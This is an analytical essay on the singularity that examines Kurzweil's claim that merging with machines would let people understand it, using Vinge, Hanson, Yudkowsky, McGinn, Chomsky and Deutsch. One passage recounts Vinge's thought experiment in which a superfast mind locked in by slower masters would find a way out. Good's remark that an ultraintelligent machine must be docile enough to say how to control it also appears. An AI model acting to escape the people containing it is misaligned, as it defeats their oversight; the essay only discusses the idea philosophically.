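# The Singularity, Human Understanding and the Idea of Merging with Machines

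## What is the claim about the singularity and human understanding?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period when technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes too fast or too deeply for unaided people to follow. For decades, mostly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers discussed the idea, but in 2026 it became a common topic in business. Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed in July, and that the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in August that the singularity had begun on January 1. Most of this discussion is about the speed of AI-driven change and how people struggle to keep up with it.

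Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who wrote the 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, also claimed that people could respond to the singularity by merging with machines. This means joining their brains to computers so closely that the two work as one mind. He argued that people who did this would be able to understand the singularity, while everyone else could only watch it happen.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as the nearly vertical stretch of an exponential curve. The growth rates stay finite and the curve has no mathematical break, but he writes that the event looks like an abrupt break in progress from "our currently limited framework". He stresses the word "currently" because he expects the singularity to bring "a change in the nature of our ability to understand". This will happen, he writes, because "we will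 become vastly smarter as we merge with our technology." Fifteen pages earlier, he says that history seems to rupture from the viewpoint of "unenhanced biological humanity", meaning people who have not raised their abilities above the healthy human level.

For Kurzweil, the break depends on the observer, much as the horizon at sea depends on where the sailor stands.

### Where the word comes from

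The word "singularity" was first used in mathematics. The function y = 1/x has a singularity at x = 0, because y grows past every finite limit as x approaches zero and has no value at zero. Physicists then applied the word to the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Kurzweil quotes the sentence as von Neumann's, but Ulam does not put it in quotation marks, so it is unclear how much of the wording is von Neumann's.

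That sentence doesn't refer to superhuman machines or human understanding. Another remark in the memoir is closer to Kurzweil's subject. Late in life, von Neumann, one of the most versatile mathematicians of his century, regretted that no single brain could still have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics.

The idea of superhuman machines entered the discussion with the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the core of Good's argument. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence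 far behind. Good added that this would be the last invention people need to make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Kurzweil uses the same passage as an epigraph but stops just before this condition. The omission is a pity, because the condition shows that Good pictured people as staying outside the machine and depending on what it tells them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in that 1993 essay, first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the event. He argued that people solve problems far faster than natural selection does because they can run "what-ifs" in their heads, and that minds able to run them much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from animals. Old models of the world would then be useless. He reported that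 science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable.

### Who is shut out

Vinge thinks we cannot understand what comes after the singularity, and he offers only analogies for it. Kurzweil thinks people who merge with machines will be able to understand it and others will not, though even today's brains can make out something of it. He uses the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, as a metaphor for the singularity and calls looking past it "difficult, although not impossible".

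The contrast between Vinge and Kurzweil is real but easy to exaggerate. Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise, and one was a computer interface so intimate that its users would count as superhuman themselves. He used the term intelligence amplification for work that makes people more capable through tools, networks or implants, rather than building a separate artificial mind. He thought this was probably an easier road than pure AI, and he liked that it "allows our participation in a kind of transcendence". He could even imagine a future in which "we" understand the deepest mysteries. Both men allow that an enhanced mind might understand what ordinary humans cannot, but Vinge was less comfortable than Kurzweil with calling that mind "us". He asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have, looking back, with the soul it used to be.

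Kurzweil presents the offer in a dialogue at the end of *The Six Epochs*. Molly, a woman of 2004, talks to George, a machine intelligence of 2048, and worries that he will keep her happy but ignorant. George answers that she will be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, and the character Ray explains that she would do this by becoming "enhanced". George will be devoted to her even if she prefers to stay as she is, but Molly sees herself ending up as a "revered pet". In this picture, an unenhanced person can keep her comfort and safety but gives up understanding.

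### The later versions

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil now defines the singularity as the event in which people merge with AI by connecting their brains to the cloud, which he expects around 2045. He keeps the metaphor of a singularity because it captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift at our present level of intelligence. He then promises that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt."

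The promise has changed in two ways since 2005. It now has a deadline, since enhancement that came too late would not help. It also uses "adapt", which is a weaker verb than "understand", because people can adapt to a new tax code without understanding the reasons for it. Elsewhere in the 2024 book, however, Kurzweil promises much more, including thought "vastly more complex and abstract" than anything we can now imagine. He does not distinguish the modest claim that merged people will keep pace from the ambitious claim that they will think thoughts no present brain can hold, though evidence for the first would do little to support the second. He has also grown a little more cautious about describing life after the singularity. In 2005 he thought people could already make meaningful statements about it, but in 2024 he writes that nobody can say with confidence what it will be like.

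His most recent statement is even looser. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a set of short opinions from November, Kurzweil said that people will be able to consider things that were impossible to consider even a year earlier. "We expand how we think," he said, and he called this the definition of humans. He has a stake in the matter because he advises Subsense, a company developing a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. But his example of the expansion was putting language inside a machine, and he pointed out that engineers have already done this. That machine is outside the brain, so if using it counts as expanding who we are, some of what he predicts has already happened without a merger.

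### What "understanding" means here

To understand something is to grasp why it is so and to be able to use that grasp in new cases, which is more than knowing that it is so. Kurzweil does not define understanding in *The Six Epochs*. He comes closest when he lists the strengths of human intelligence, which include the ability to build mental models of reality and run "what-if" experiments by varying parts of them. This is a fair start, because working out what would happen if one part were different takes more than knowing a fact.

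Three other abilities look like understanding from a distance.

Predicting what a system will do is different from having a feeling for how it behaves. In the 1930s von Neumann became fascinated by turbulence, and he went on to study the equations of fluid flow. According to Ulam, the phenomena they describe defied "even qualitative insight" by the methods of the time. Von Neumann turned to numerical calculation, and eventually to electronic computers. The calculations could give him numbers for a particular flow, and he hoped that studying those numbers would give him a feeling for how such systems behave.

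A person can also perform a task without understanding it. Kurzweil recalls that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Anyone relaying that computer's moves to the board would also have beaten Kasparov, without learning anything about chess.

Finally, a person can have an answer without understanding it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted online 722 mathematical papers, written by an unreleased model, that address more than 370 unsolved problems. Kahn reports that people will need months, perhaps years, to work through the proofs and understand them.

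This matters for Kurzweil's inference from "vastly smarter" to a change in understanding. The machine strengths he lists in 2005 are exact recall of billions of facts, tireless repetition of a skill at high speed, and rapid sharing of knowledge between machines. These are strengths in having answers and performing tasks. He would presumably reply that a merger combines them with the human gift for building models, and this reply has some merit. People often lose track of a long argument because they cannot keep all of it in mind at once, and a larger working memory might fix that. But this is a hypothesis about what extra capacity does to a mind, and it needs its own evidence.

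### Three degrees of merging

"Merging" covers procedures that have little in common. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, the philosophers Turner and Schneider (2020) sort enhancements into six kinds, from education and drugs to brain implants and uploading whole minds. Three degrees of closeness between person and machine are enough to discuss Kurzweil's claim.

**Using external tools.** The contents of a diary, phone or AI assistant reach the brain through the senses. Such tools can raise performance a good deal. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. Kurzweil does not think external tools are enough. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that at a Subsense event in September he described external devices as a barrier that slows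 people's access to AI, and said the aim is to merge the smartphone with the brain.

**Adding devices to a brain** leaves the brain whole while a device reads from it or stimulates it. Implants from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, let people with paralysis control computers by thought. This therapy restores a lost ability, whereas Kurzweil's claim requires enhancement. Subsense, which hopes to avoid surgery, is still experimenting on mice.

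Some enhancements replace brain tissue with artificial parts that take over the neurons' work. Turner and Schneider call these "substrate replacing". They imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package named Merge, which gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

Adding machine parts to a mind can come close to replacing it, even if no neurons are removed. Kurzweil expects the biological part of a merged mind to stay at a fixed capacity while the added part keeps growing, until the added part does nearly all the thinking.

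### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has five steps. Each can fail even if the other four are sound.

1. *Technological change accelerates, with machine intelligence driving it.* Vinge himself described how this might go wrong. If engineers never manage to automate design work, hardware progress levels off, and the world gets a golden age that is also an end of progress.
2. *Unaided minds fall behind.* Kurzweil considers this obvious. It would be false if good explanations, perhaps written by the machines themselves, could bring ordinary people up to date however quickly the discoveries came.
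3. *Engineers can join machines to brains closely enough for the two to think together.* Biology may not allow it. Vinge, who favoured the research, warned that just sticking a grid of high-bandwidth receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it".
4. *Joined minds understand more.* They might instead retrieve, calculate and perform more, with no better grasp of why anything is so.
5. *The people who join are still there to do the understanding.* Turner and Schneider point out that a person cannot survive the loss of an essential property, one of the features that make her who she is, and philosophers disagree about which features those are. Schneider warns in Fortune that after too many changes the person who remains "may not even be you".

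The whole argument is less likely to hold than any single step. Someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about 33 percent. Kurzweil also supports some steps better than others. The charts in *The Six Epochs*, which show milestones of evolution and technology, all concern acceleration. He supports the step from joined minds to greater understanding with the list of pooled strengths and the conversation with George.

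He also writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will carry on a civilization that already consists of people and machines together. If "we" means that civilization, then we will understand more as soon as the machines do, and his prediction will come true even if no one has merged with them. But that would not help Molly, who asked how *she* was going to keep up.

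## Would faster change outrun human understanding?

Kurzweil thinks it obvious that unaided minds will fall behind. People may not have enough time to take in everything new, or they may lack the kind of mind needed to understand it, however much time they have. Kurzweil's calculations are all about time, while Vinge worried more about the kind of mind. The case for merging depends on Vinge's concern, because a good summary would also help someone who is only short of time.

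### The law of accelerating returns

In *Kurzweil's Law*, a short statement for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2004) explains his law of accelerating returns as positive feedback. Each stage of evolution uses the more capable methods that the previous stage produced, so it goes faster. In his account, evolution created people, who created technology and now use it to create better technology. He concludes that the rate of progress grows exponentially.

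In *The Six Epochs* he says that the rate of "paradigm shift", his term for a change in basic technical approach, doubles every decade. From this he gets his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

The sum is easy to check. Let the rate in 2000 be one year of progress per calendar year. It reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after twenty and 1,024 after a hundred. If every decade counts in full at its closing rate, the total is

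10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

But the rate reaches those values only at the end of each decade. If it climbs smoothly, the total is the area under the curve:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

So Kurzweil's method overcounts progress by more than a third. It also explains his claim that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years, where the smooth curve gives 30. His claim that twenty years of progress will take fourteen fits neither method, since his gives ten years and the smooth curve gives about twelve and a half. Both methods support his comparison between centuries, because each gives the twenty-first century 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, which matches his "about one thousand times".

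The doubling time affects the total far more than the overcounting does. If the rate of progress doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, the smooth total falls from 14,800 years to about 900. Nobody can measure a "year of progress" well enough to tell which doubling time is right.

Kurzweil writes that when scientists are a million times more intelligent and work a million times faster, an hour will bring a century of progress. A million hours is 114 years, so the greater speed alone accounts for the century, and the figure includes nothing for the greater intelligence. The same is true of his milder example, in which scientists a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster experience a year as a millennium.

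Faster thinking doesn't speed up research by the same factor, either. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a set of comments the economist Robin Hanson collected in 1998, the philosopher Max More pointed out that even a superfast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results. If a tenth of a project's time goes to experiments that nobody can hurry, thinking a million times faster makes the project at most ten times faster. Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to speed up physical work too, but his calculation about the hour and the century simply assumes that physical work keeps pace with thinking.

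### The milestone charts

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration over the very long run is charts of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall near a straight line, and the time between milestones gets shorter towards the present.

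A list of events can produce that line without any acceleration. Suppose a chronicler picks one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and they form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Anyone who records recent history in more detail than ancient history, in roughly this proportion, will get a similar line. A chronicler who did this in 1500 would have found that history was speeding up towards 1500.

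Kurzweil anticipates part of this objection. He says that the line does not depend on his own choice of events, and he plots fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He then plots 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis found by grouping similar events from the lists, which Kurzweil says removes the noise. Grouping does remove errors that differ from list to list, but it cannot remove a bias that the compilers share because they all lived at the recent end of history. Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* names Modis among the academics who dispute that a singularity is coming.

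The straight line also doesn't fit Kurzweil's theory, because exponential growth would not produce one on these axes. A straight line means that the gaps shrink towards zero as the dates approach the present, so the rate of change would become infinite on the day someone drew the chart. That is inconsistent with both Kurzweil's finite growth rates and his date of 2045 for the singularity.

Technology plainly changed faster in the twentieth century than in the tenth. But the charts cannot support a doubling time of ten years, and they measure only the gaps between events, not how hard the events are to understand.

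### Does progress get harder?

Problems may get harder as tools get better, which would offset Kurzweil's feedback loop. In his comment on Vinge, Hanson argued that people make the easiest improvements first. He noted that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, but chips were improving no faster than before, because the engineers' tasks had also grown harder.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) wrote that historical trends suggested the world economy might move to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half. That is about a hundred years later than Kurzweil's date.

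In his replies to the commentators, Vinge described how progress might stall, a scenario he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Moore's Law is the rule of thumb that chips double in density every couple of years. In Vinge's scenario, the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount. Exponential growth in computers would then bring only linear growth in what they can do. Vinge did not claim this was true, but he listed symptoms to watch for. A run of failures in large software projects would point to a stall, while a turn to "non-deterministic, biological approaches" would point to the singularity. Today's leading AI systems come close to the second symptom, because they are neural networks that engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line.

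The best-known argument of this kind is about the brain. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which described a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that a detailed understanding by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, and he did not expect human-level AI by then.

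In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) objected that Allen did not appear to have read his book and had cited only an essay from 2001. The complaint is fair but doesn't answer Allen's argument. Kurzweil had given a better answer in *The Six Epochs*, where he accuses experts of "scientist's pessimism", meaning that they are too absorbed in current difficulties to allow for future tools. He recalls that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish the rest in fifteen years. But a lab that doubles its output every year can go from a ten-thousandth of a genome per year to a whole genome per year in just over thirteen years.

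The example is better evidence about gathering data than about understanding it, because a complete transcript of the genome does not explain what the genes do. Kurzweil expected brain research to follow the same path. He noted in 2005 that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and predicted that within two decades researchers would understand in detail how every region of the brain works. They had not reached that understanding by the end of 2025.

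So Allen and Greaves were right about the brain, but the complexity brake did not hold back AI as they expected. Engineers built AI from scratch, and their machines now solve open problems in mathematics. This leaves Kurzweil with a different problem from the one Allen and Greaves raised. People can build a powerful AI without understanding the brain, but it is much harder to see how they could join one to a brain they don't understand. The complexity brake may therefore slow the merger more than it slows the machines that the merger is supposed to help people understand.

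### What speed alone would do

Even if Kurzweil is right about the pace, it takes far less time to learn a discovery than to make it. A physics student covers three centuries of work in a few years, because teachers leave out the dead ends and explain the rest in a sensible order. If progress were a hundred times faster, a student would not need a hundred times longer to learn any particular result.

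People would lose the overview. Von Neumann already regretted its loss in pure mathematics, and OpenAI's 722 papers make the problem much larger. Each person would have to choose what to understand and would know most other things only secondhand. But most people already live this way. Hanson observed that groups understand things that none of their members do, and manage systems too complex for any one person. The programmer Damien Sullivan, another commentator, held that a broad-minded person could understand anything a superior mind came up with, "given time and data".

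Kurzweil mentions critics who argued that acceleration must stop once it becomes too fast for people to follow. He replies that it will continue because machines will take over the work. This is a good reply, but it implies that progress doesn't need people to understand it. People would then have to want that understanding for its own sake, or to have some say in what happens.

### The dog at high speed

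In 1993, Vinge distinguished the speed of thought from its quality in an argument about whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, they would surely find a way out. He called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At that speed, three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the mind.

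By "strong superhumanity", Vinge meant more than a mind that runs faster. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living, and the expected answer is no. He could describe strong superhumanity only in outline, but he thought that such minds would exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidth than speech allows and might copy and merge parts of themselves.

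Kurzweil's calculation that an hour could bring a century of progress describes only weak superhumanity. If merging made Molly's thoughts a million times faster and changed nothing else, she could catch up on everything a person can learn. But if Vinge is right that speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insight, she could spend a thousand years on a strongly superhuman idea and still not understand it. She would need a different kind of mind, and Kurzweil's calculation doesn't show that merging would give her one.

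The "opaque wall" that Vinge said science-fiction writers had run into is part of this second problem. He wrote that they could once set their most extravagant fantasies millions of years ahead. Galactic empires had seemed to belong to a posthuman age, but now even interplanetary ones did. Writers could still imagine the machines, but they could not write convincing characters who were much cleverer than themselves.

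Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. Hanson's commentators surprised him by mostly disputing his claim that people could not understand what would come after such machines. Hanson himself objected to Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish, which have no idea what humans are doing. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, while people can and also have sciences of the mind to draw on. He saw little reason to think that a new concept would be impossible to explain to them. On this view, humans have already crossed a threshold by acquiring language and abstract thought, and minds beyond it differ in how much they can handle and how quickly. Animals such as goldfish and dogs have not crossed it, so their failure to understand people is not evidence that people would fail to understand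 more intelligent minds.

I think this is the better argument, though it is far from conclusive. A threshold that looks like the last one to us might not be, just as a dog able to consider the question would presumably think smell was enough. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he would now defend only the milder claim that progress in their world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted this and noted that Vinge "for some reason still likes to use" the word "unknowable". In a conference talk seven years later, Vinge (2005) described what lies beyond the singularity as "less knowable/predictable than before".

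He also suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. It would receive conclusions from a vast unconscious organisation, much as people receive hunches, so the whole creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. The creature could be right about nearly everything without understanding why, which should trouble anyone who hopes to understand more by merging with machines.

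### Failing to predict and failing to understand

People use the word "singularity" for several different claims. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and its risks, distinguished three. The first is that technological change accelerates, and he listed Kurzweil as an advocate. The second, Good's idea, is that smarter minds will design still smarter ones. The third, which he attributed to Vinge, is the "event horizon". Its strong form holds that you must be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable.

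Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong forms of these claims conflict, although the moderate forms support each other. Someone who extends today's curves to 2099 claims to foresee what minds far beyond their own will do. Kurzweil comes close to this when he writes that by the end of the century machine intelligence will be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than human intelligence. He can avoid the contradiction because he also says that people can foresee a little of what lies beyond the Singularity. But the more an ordinary brain can foresee, the less anyone needs to merge with machines to understand it.

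Even the strong event-horizon claim is only about prediction. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. He is right that you would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But a weaker player can predict that the computer will beat him, and can study the game afterwards to work out why a move was good.

Students now easily learn many scientific results that nobody foresaw. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist among Hanson's commentators, gave an example. In 1982 two groups of physicists noticed that the laws of quantum mechanics forbid any device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof was easy to follow and used only elementary facts known since the 1920s, yet for about half a century nobody had seen the result coming. In a sense every discovery is unforeseen, because anyone who could predict it in full detail would already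 have made it.

Understanding something does not guarantee that we can predict it, as Nielsen remarked. Meteorologists, for example, know why storms form but cannot predict where one will be in a month.

Kurzweil's metaphor of the event horizon is misleading here because an observer can stay outside a black hole, whereas people who live through a technological change cannot stay behind and can later look back on it. Vinge partly accepted this in the debate with Hanson's commentators. He agreed that people who became greater than human would see the singularity as a horizon that recedes as they advance, and he thought they might take the change calmly. He kept the word "singularity" partly because he doubted that they would still be the same people.

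The science-fiction writers' trouble shows that they could not write the story in advance, which is weak evidence that people will fail to understand the singularity once it has happened. The comparison with a dog is more worrying, because a dog that lived through the invention of the telephone understood it no better afterwards.

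## Are there truths a human mind could never grasp?

A dog's failure to understand the telephone is an example of cognitive closure, in which a mind's makeup prevents it from ever grasping some truth. If people are closed to some truths too, altering the human mind could let them understand things they otherwise never could, as Kurzweil hopes. If not, enhancement would give them only more speed and memory.

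Some truths are out of reach only because of their size. Nobody will live long enough to read the sum of two numbers with a trillion trillion digits each. But anyone who can add knows what kind of thing that sum is, whereas a dog has no idea what a telephone call is.

The classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical theorem, is a useful test case. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and mathematicians build all other finite groups from the finite simple groups, much as they build whole numbers from primes. The theorem's list of finite simple groups is short, but its proof is long. Ruelle (2022), in *The nature of properly human mathematics*, dates the proof to 2004 and puts it at 10,000 to 20,000 pages across many papers.

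At ten pages a day, an expert could read 15,000 pages in about four years, but she could not keep them all in mind. Ruelle estimates that working memory, the short-term store people use for thinking, holds about seven objects. He also distinguishes checking a long computer proof step by step from understanding it as a whole. The mathematician Pierre Deligne told him that a proof ensures that a statement is true and also helps people understand it, particularly by relating it to other statements. A reader who had checked every page of the classification might be sure it was true but have little understanding of it.

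### McGinn's argument

The philosopher Colin McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure". *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind as closed to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that theory. The theory can still be true, and another kind of mind might find it easy. For example, a monkey may be able to understand things that a rat cannot.

McGinn thinks people can never understand how brains produce consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain is responsible, because the alternative would be a miracle. People could look for this property by examining their own experience or by studying the brain. Introspection shows a person her experiences but not how they depend on her neurons. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and McGinn cannot see how any arrangement of things in space could explain why someone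 has experiences.

Scientists often get past the limits of their senses by inferring things they cannot see, such as molecules. McGinn replies that people infer only what they need to explain their data. Observations of the brain include shapes, colours and electrical activity, but no experiences, so scientists would never need the missing property to explain what they observe.

McGinn's argument depends largely on what people can imagine. He asks readers to think of a visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery of consciousness, and predicts that they will fail. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis object in *The end of science?* (2020) that he confuses two conditions. In representational closure, people cannot form an accurate theory of something. In imaginative closure, they have the theory but cannot grasp it intuitively. Mathematicians can count the edges of a tesseract, a four-dimensional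 cube, and work out its symmetries, but they probably cannot picture one. McGinn's bafflement is at best evidence of imaginative closure, since physicists are also baffled by quantum mechanics, yet it makes extremely accurate predictions.

In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu accepts that a natural solution could exist that people can never find, but argues that McGinn's particular reasons for thinking people can't find it are also reasons to doubt that it exists.

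McGinn's argument is about a missing concept. The classification of finite simple groups is hard to grasp because its proof is so long, though mathematicians have all the concepts they need to follow any given page.

### From rats to people

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. Critics call the belief in such mysteries "mysterianism", but Chomsky (2014) says in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that "truism" would be a better name. Rats never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers because they lack the concept. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings. Chomsky expects that whatever makes the mind good at forming some ideas likewise prevents it from forming others.

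This makes it likely that human minds have limits of some kind, but it does not show where the limits are or whether anything true and important lies beyond them. Boudry and colleagues compare an adding machine with a universal computer, which can carry out any computation given the right program and enough memory. Both have a definite structure, but only the adding machine is confined to a few kinds of calculation. If animal minds are like adding machines and human minds are like computers, we can learn little about people from the failures of rats.

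They also imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens could have reasoned that because human brains evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, humans would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since.

Language is the obvious difference between people and rats, which can't wonder about prime numbers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted by Boudry and colleagues, says that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has raised "a topic of investigation", and so has begun the process that might answer it. But McGinn had already described a mind that could sense a problem without being able to solve it. It might well be puzzled that water freezes, yet it could never arrive at the idea of a molecule, because it could form ideas only by copying what it perceived. Mathematics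 also gives McGinn some support. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop, even though anyone can ask the question.

Dennett's reply also leaves out the questions that nobody can frame. The physicist David Wolpert (2022) discusses these in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* He stresses how limited human thought is even with the help of language, and asks whether mathematics, which people ultimately express in human language, is "also deeply limited". If it is, people may be able to pose only a narrow selection of the questions there are. Wolpert offers only "a partial, sort-of, sideways answer", and it is hard to see how he could do more, since any example he stated would be one that people can conceive.

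The history of physics is better evidence, though McGinn and Chomsky draw opposite lessons from it. In Isaac Newton's theory, gravity acts across empty space with nothing passing between the bodies, an idea Newton himself thought absurd. The philosopher John Locke concluded that the nature of matter was beyond human reach. McGinn admires Locke's reasoning but concedes that Locke now looks wrong about physics. Chomsky thinks Locke was right, and that physicists quietly lowered their standards by giving up on making the world conceivable and settling for theories they could understand.

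Boudry and colleagues reply that what people find conceivable changes. It once seemed absurd that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics, while experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they have worked out why. The experts have done more than get used to a strange idea, because they can apply what they have learned to new cases. But an expert can have excellent instincts about how particles behave without knowing why nature works that way, so Chomsky's complaint is still partly right.

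### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. Universality is central to this argument, as it is to the universal quantum computer, an idea Barnum (2012) credits to Deutsch in a review of the book.

The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the main passages. Deutsch writes that brains are already universal in the range of computations they can perform. A superior mind could therefore surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He argues that calling the barrier qualitative means saying that part of the world is inexplicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

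The last step does not follow, because something can have a natural explanation that people are unable to grasp, as McGinn argues consciousness does. Chomsky replies to Deutsch that the search for better explanations may be infinite, but "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". For example, English has infinitely many sentences but does not include any Greek ones.

Running a program is different from understanding it. This is a problem for an argument Deutsch could make, that an alien's concepts must be programs of some sort and a universal machine can run any program. With enough paper and time, a person could work through every computation in an alien's brain without understanding any of its thoughts, just as someone can relay a chess computer's moves without learning chess. One commenter in the online discussion says he could compute an enormous value of a fast-growing function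 in this way, but that doing so would have little to do with understanding the result.

Deutsch also considers the software the brain runs, which he distinguished from its hardware when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *David Deutsch*. In a literacy survey, a fifth or more of American adults could not do such things as total a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they acquired the necessary knowledge and habits of thought, because nothing in their hardware prevents it except in cases of brain damage.

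He then guessed, similarly, that an ape's brain could run a human mind, but only after intricate changes to its neurons. If so, universal hardware is little help to the ape, which cannot make those changes and does not know what it is missing. Deutsch believes that people already have the software that matters and that it arrived in a single jump, though he admits in the book that this is a tentative assumption. The record of science since Newton supports his view, but it cannot rule out a second jump that people have yet to make.

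### When memory and time run out

A universal computer must have as much memory as its program requires, but people have a fixed amount. Deutsch's supporters reply that people can make more memory whenever they need it. A person's time is still limited, though. Someone who checked one step of a proof every second for eighty years, without sleeping, would get through about 2.5 billion steps. She could not finish a proof with a trillion steps, but a mind a million times faster could do it in under two weeks.

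Deutsch accepts that shortages of time and memory leave many computations undone, but he distinguishes these shortages from limits on the kinds of computation a mind can do. That distinction is sensible in the theory of computing, but in practice a shortage of time can prevent people from ever solving a problem. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may have to solve a problem to preserve the conditions in which they can solve problems.

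Enhancement could not remove this kind of limit altogether. Ruelle notes that some theorems with short statements have very long proofs, and he connects this with Turing's result about programs that may never stop. If a computer could work out, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, it could test whether a statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Turing's work implies that no procedure can test provability for every statement, so no computer can work out such a maximum. However much memory a mind has, some fairly short theorems will have proofs too long for it.

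### A proof in many heads

Boudry and colleagues think that mysterians focus too much on the single, unaided brain, since scientists also have instruments, mathematics, computers and one another. They write that probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. If there is a limit, they expect progress to become gradually harder rather than stop abruptly. They also demand that anyone who declares something a mystery show that no possible combination of tools, present or future, would help, which nobody could do. But they cannot show that the tools will always be enough, and they allow that some theories may eventually be too hard for anyone to grasp intuitively.

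Suppose ten specialists each master a tenth of the classification, and someone asks them whether the theorem would still hold without a certain assumption. Each can say whether her own part depends on it, and together they can work out which parts of the proof would fail. The group can therefore use the proof in a new case, which is a fair sign of understanding. But each specialist takes nine tenths of the argument on trust. If tricks in two parts are similar in a way that points to a simpler proof, the group may miss the similarity because nobody knows both parts well enough.

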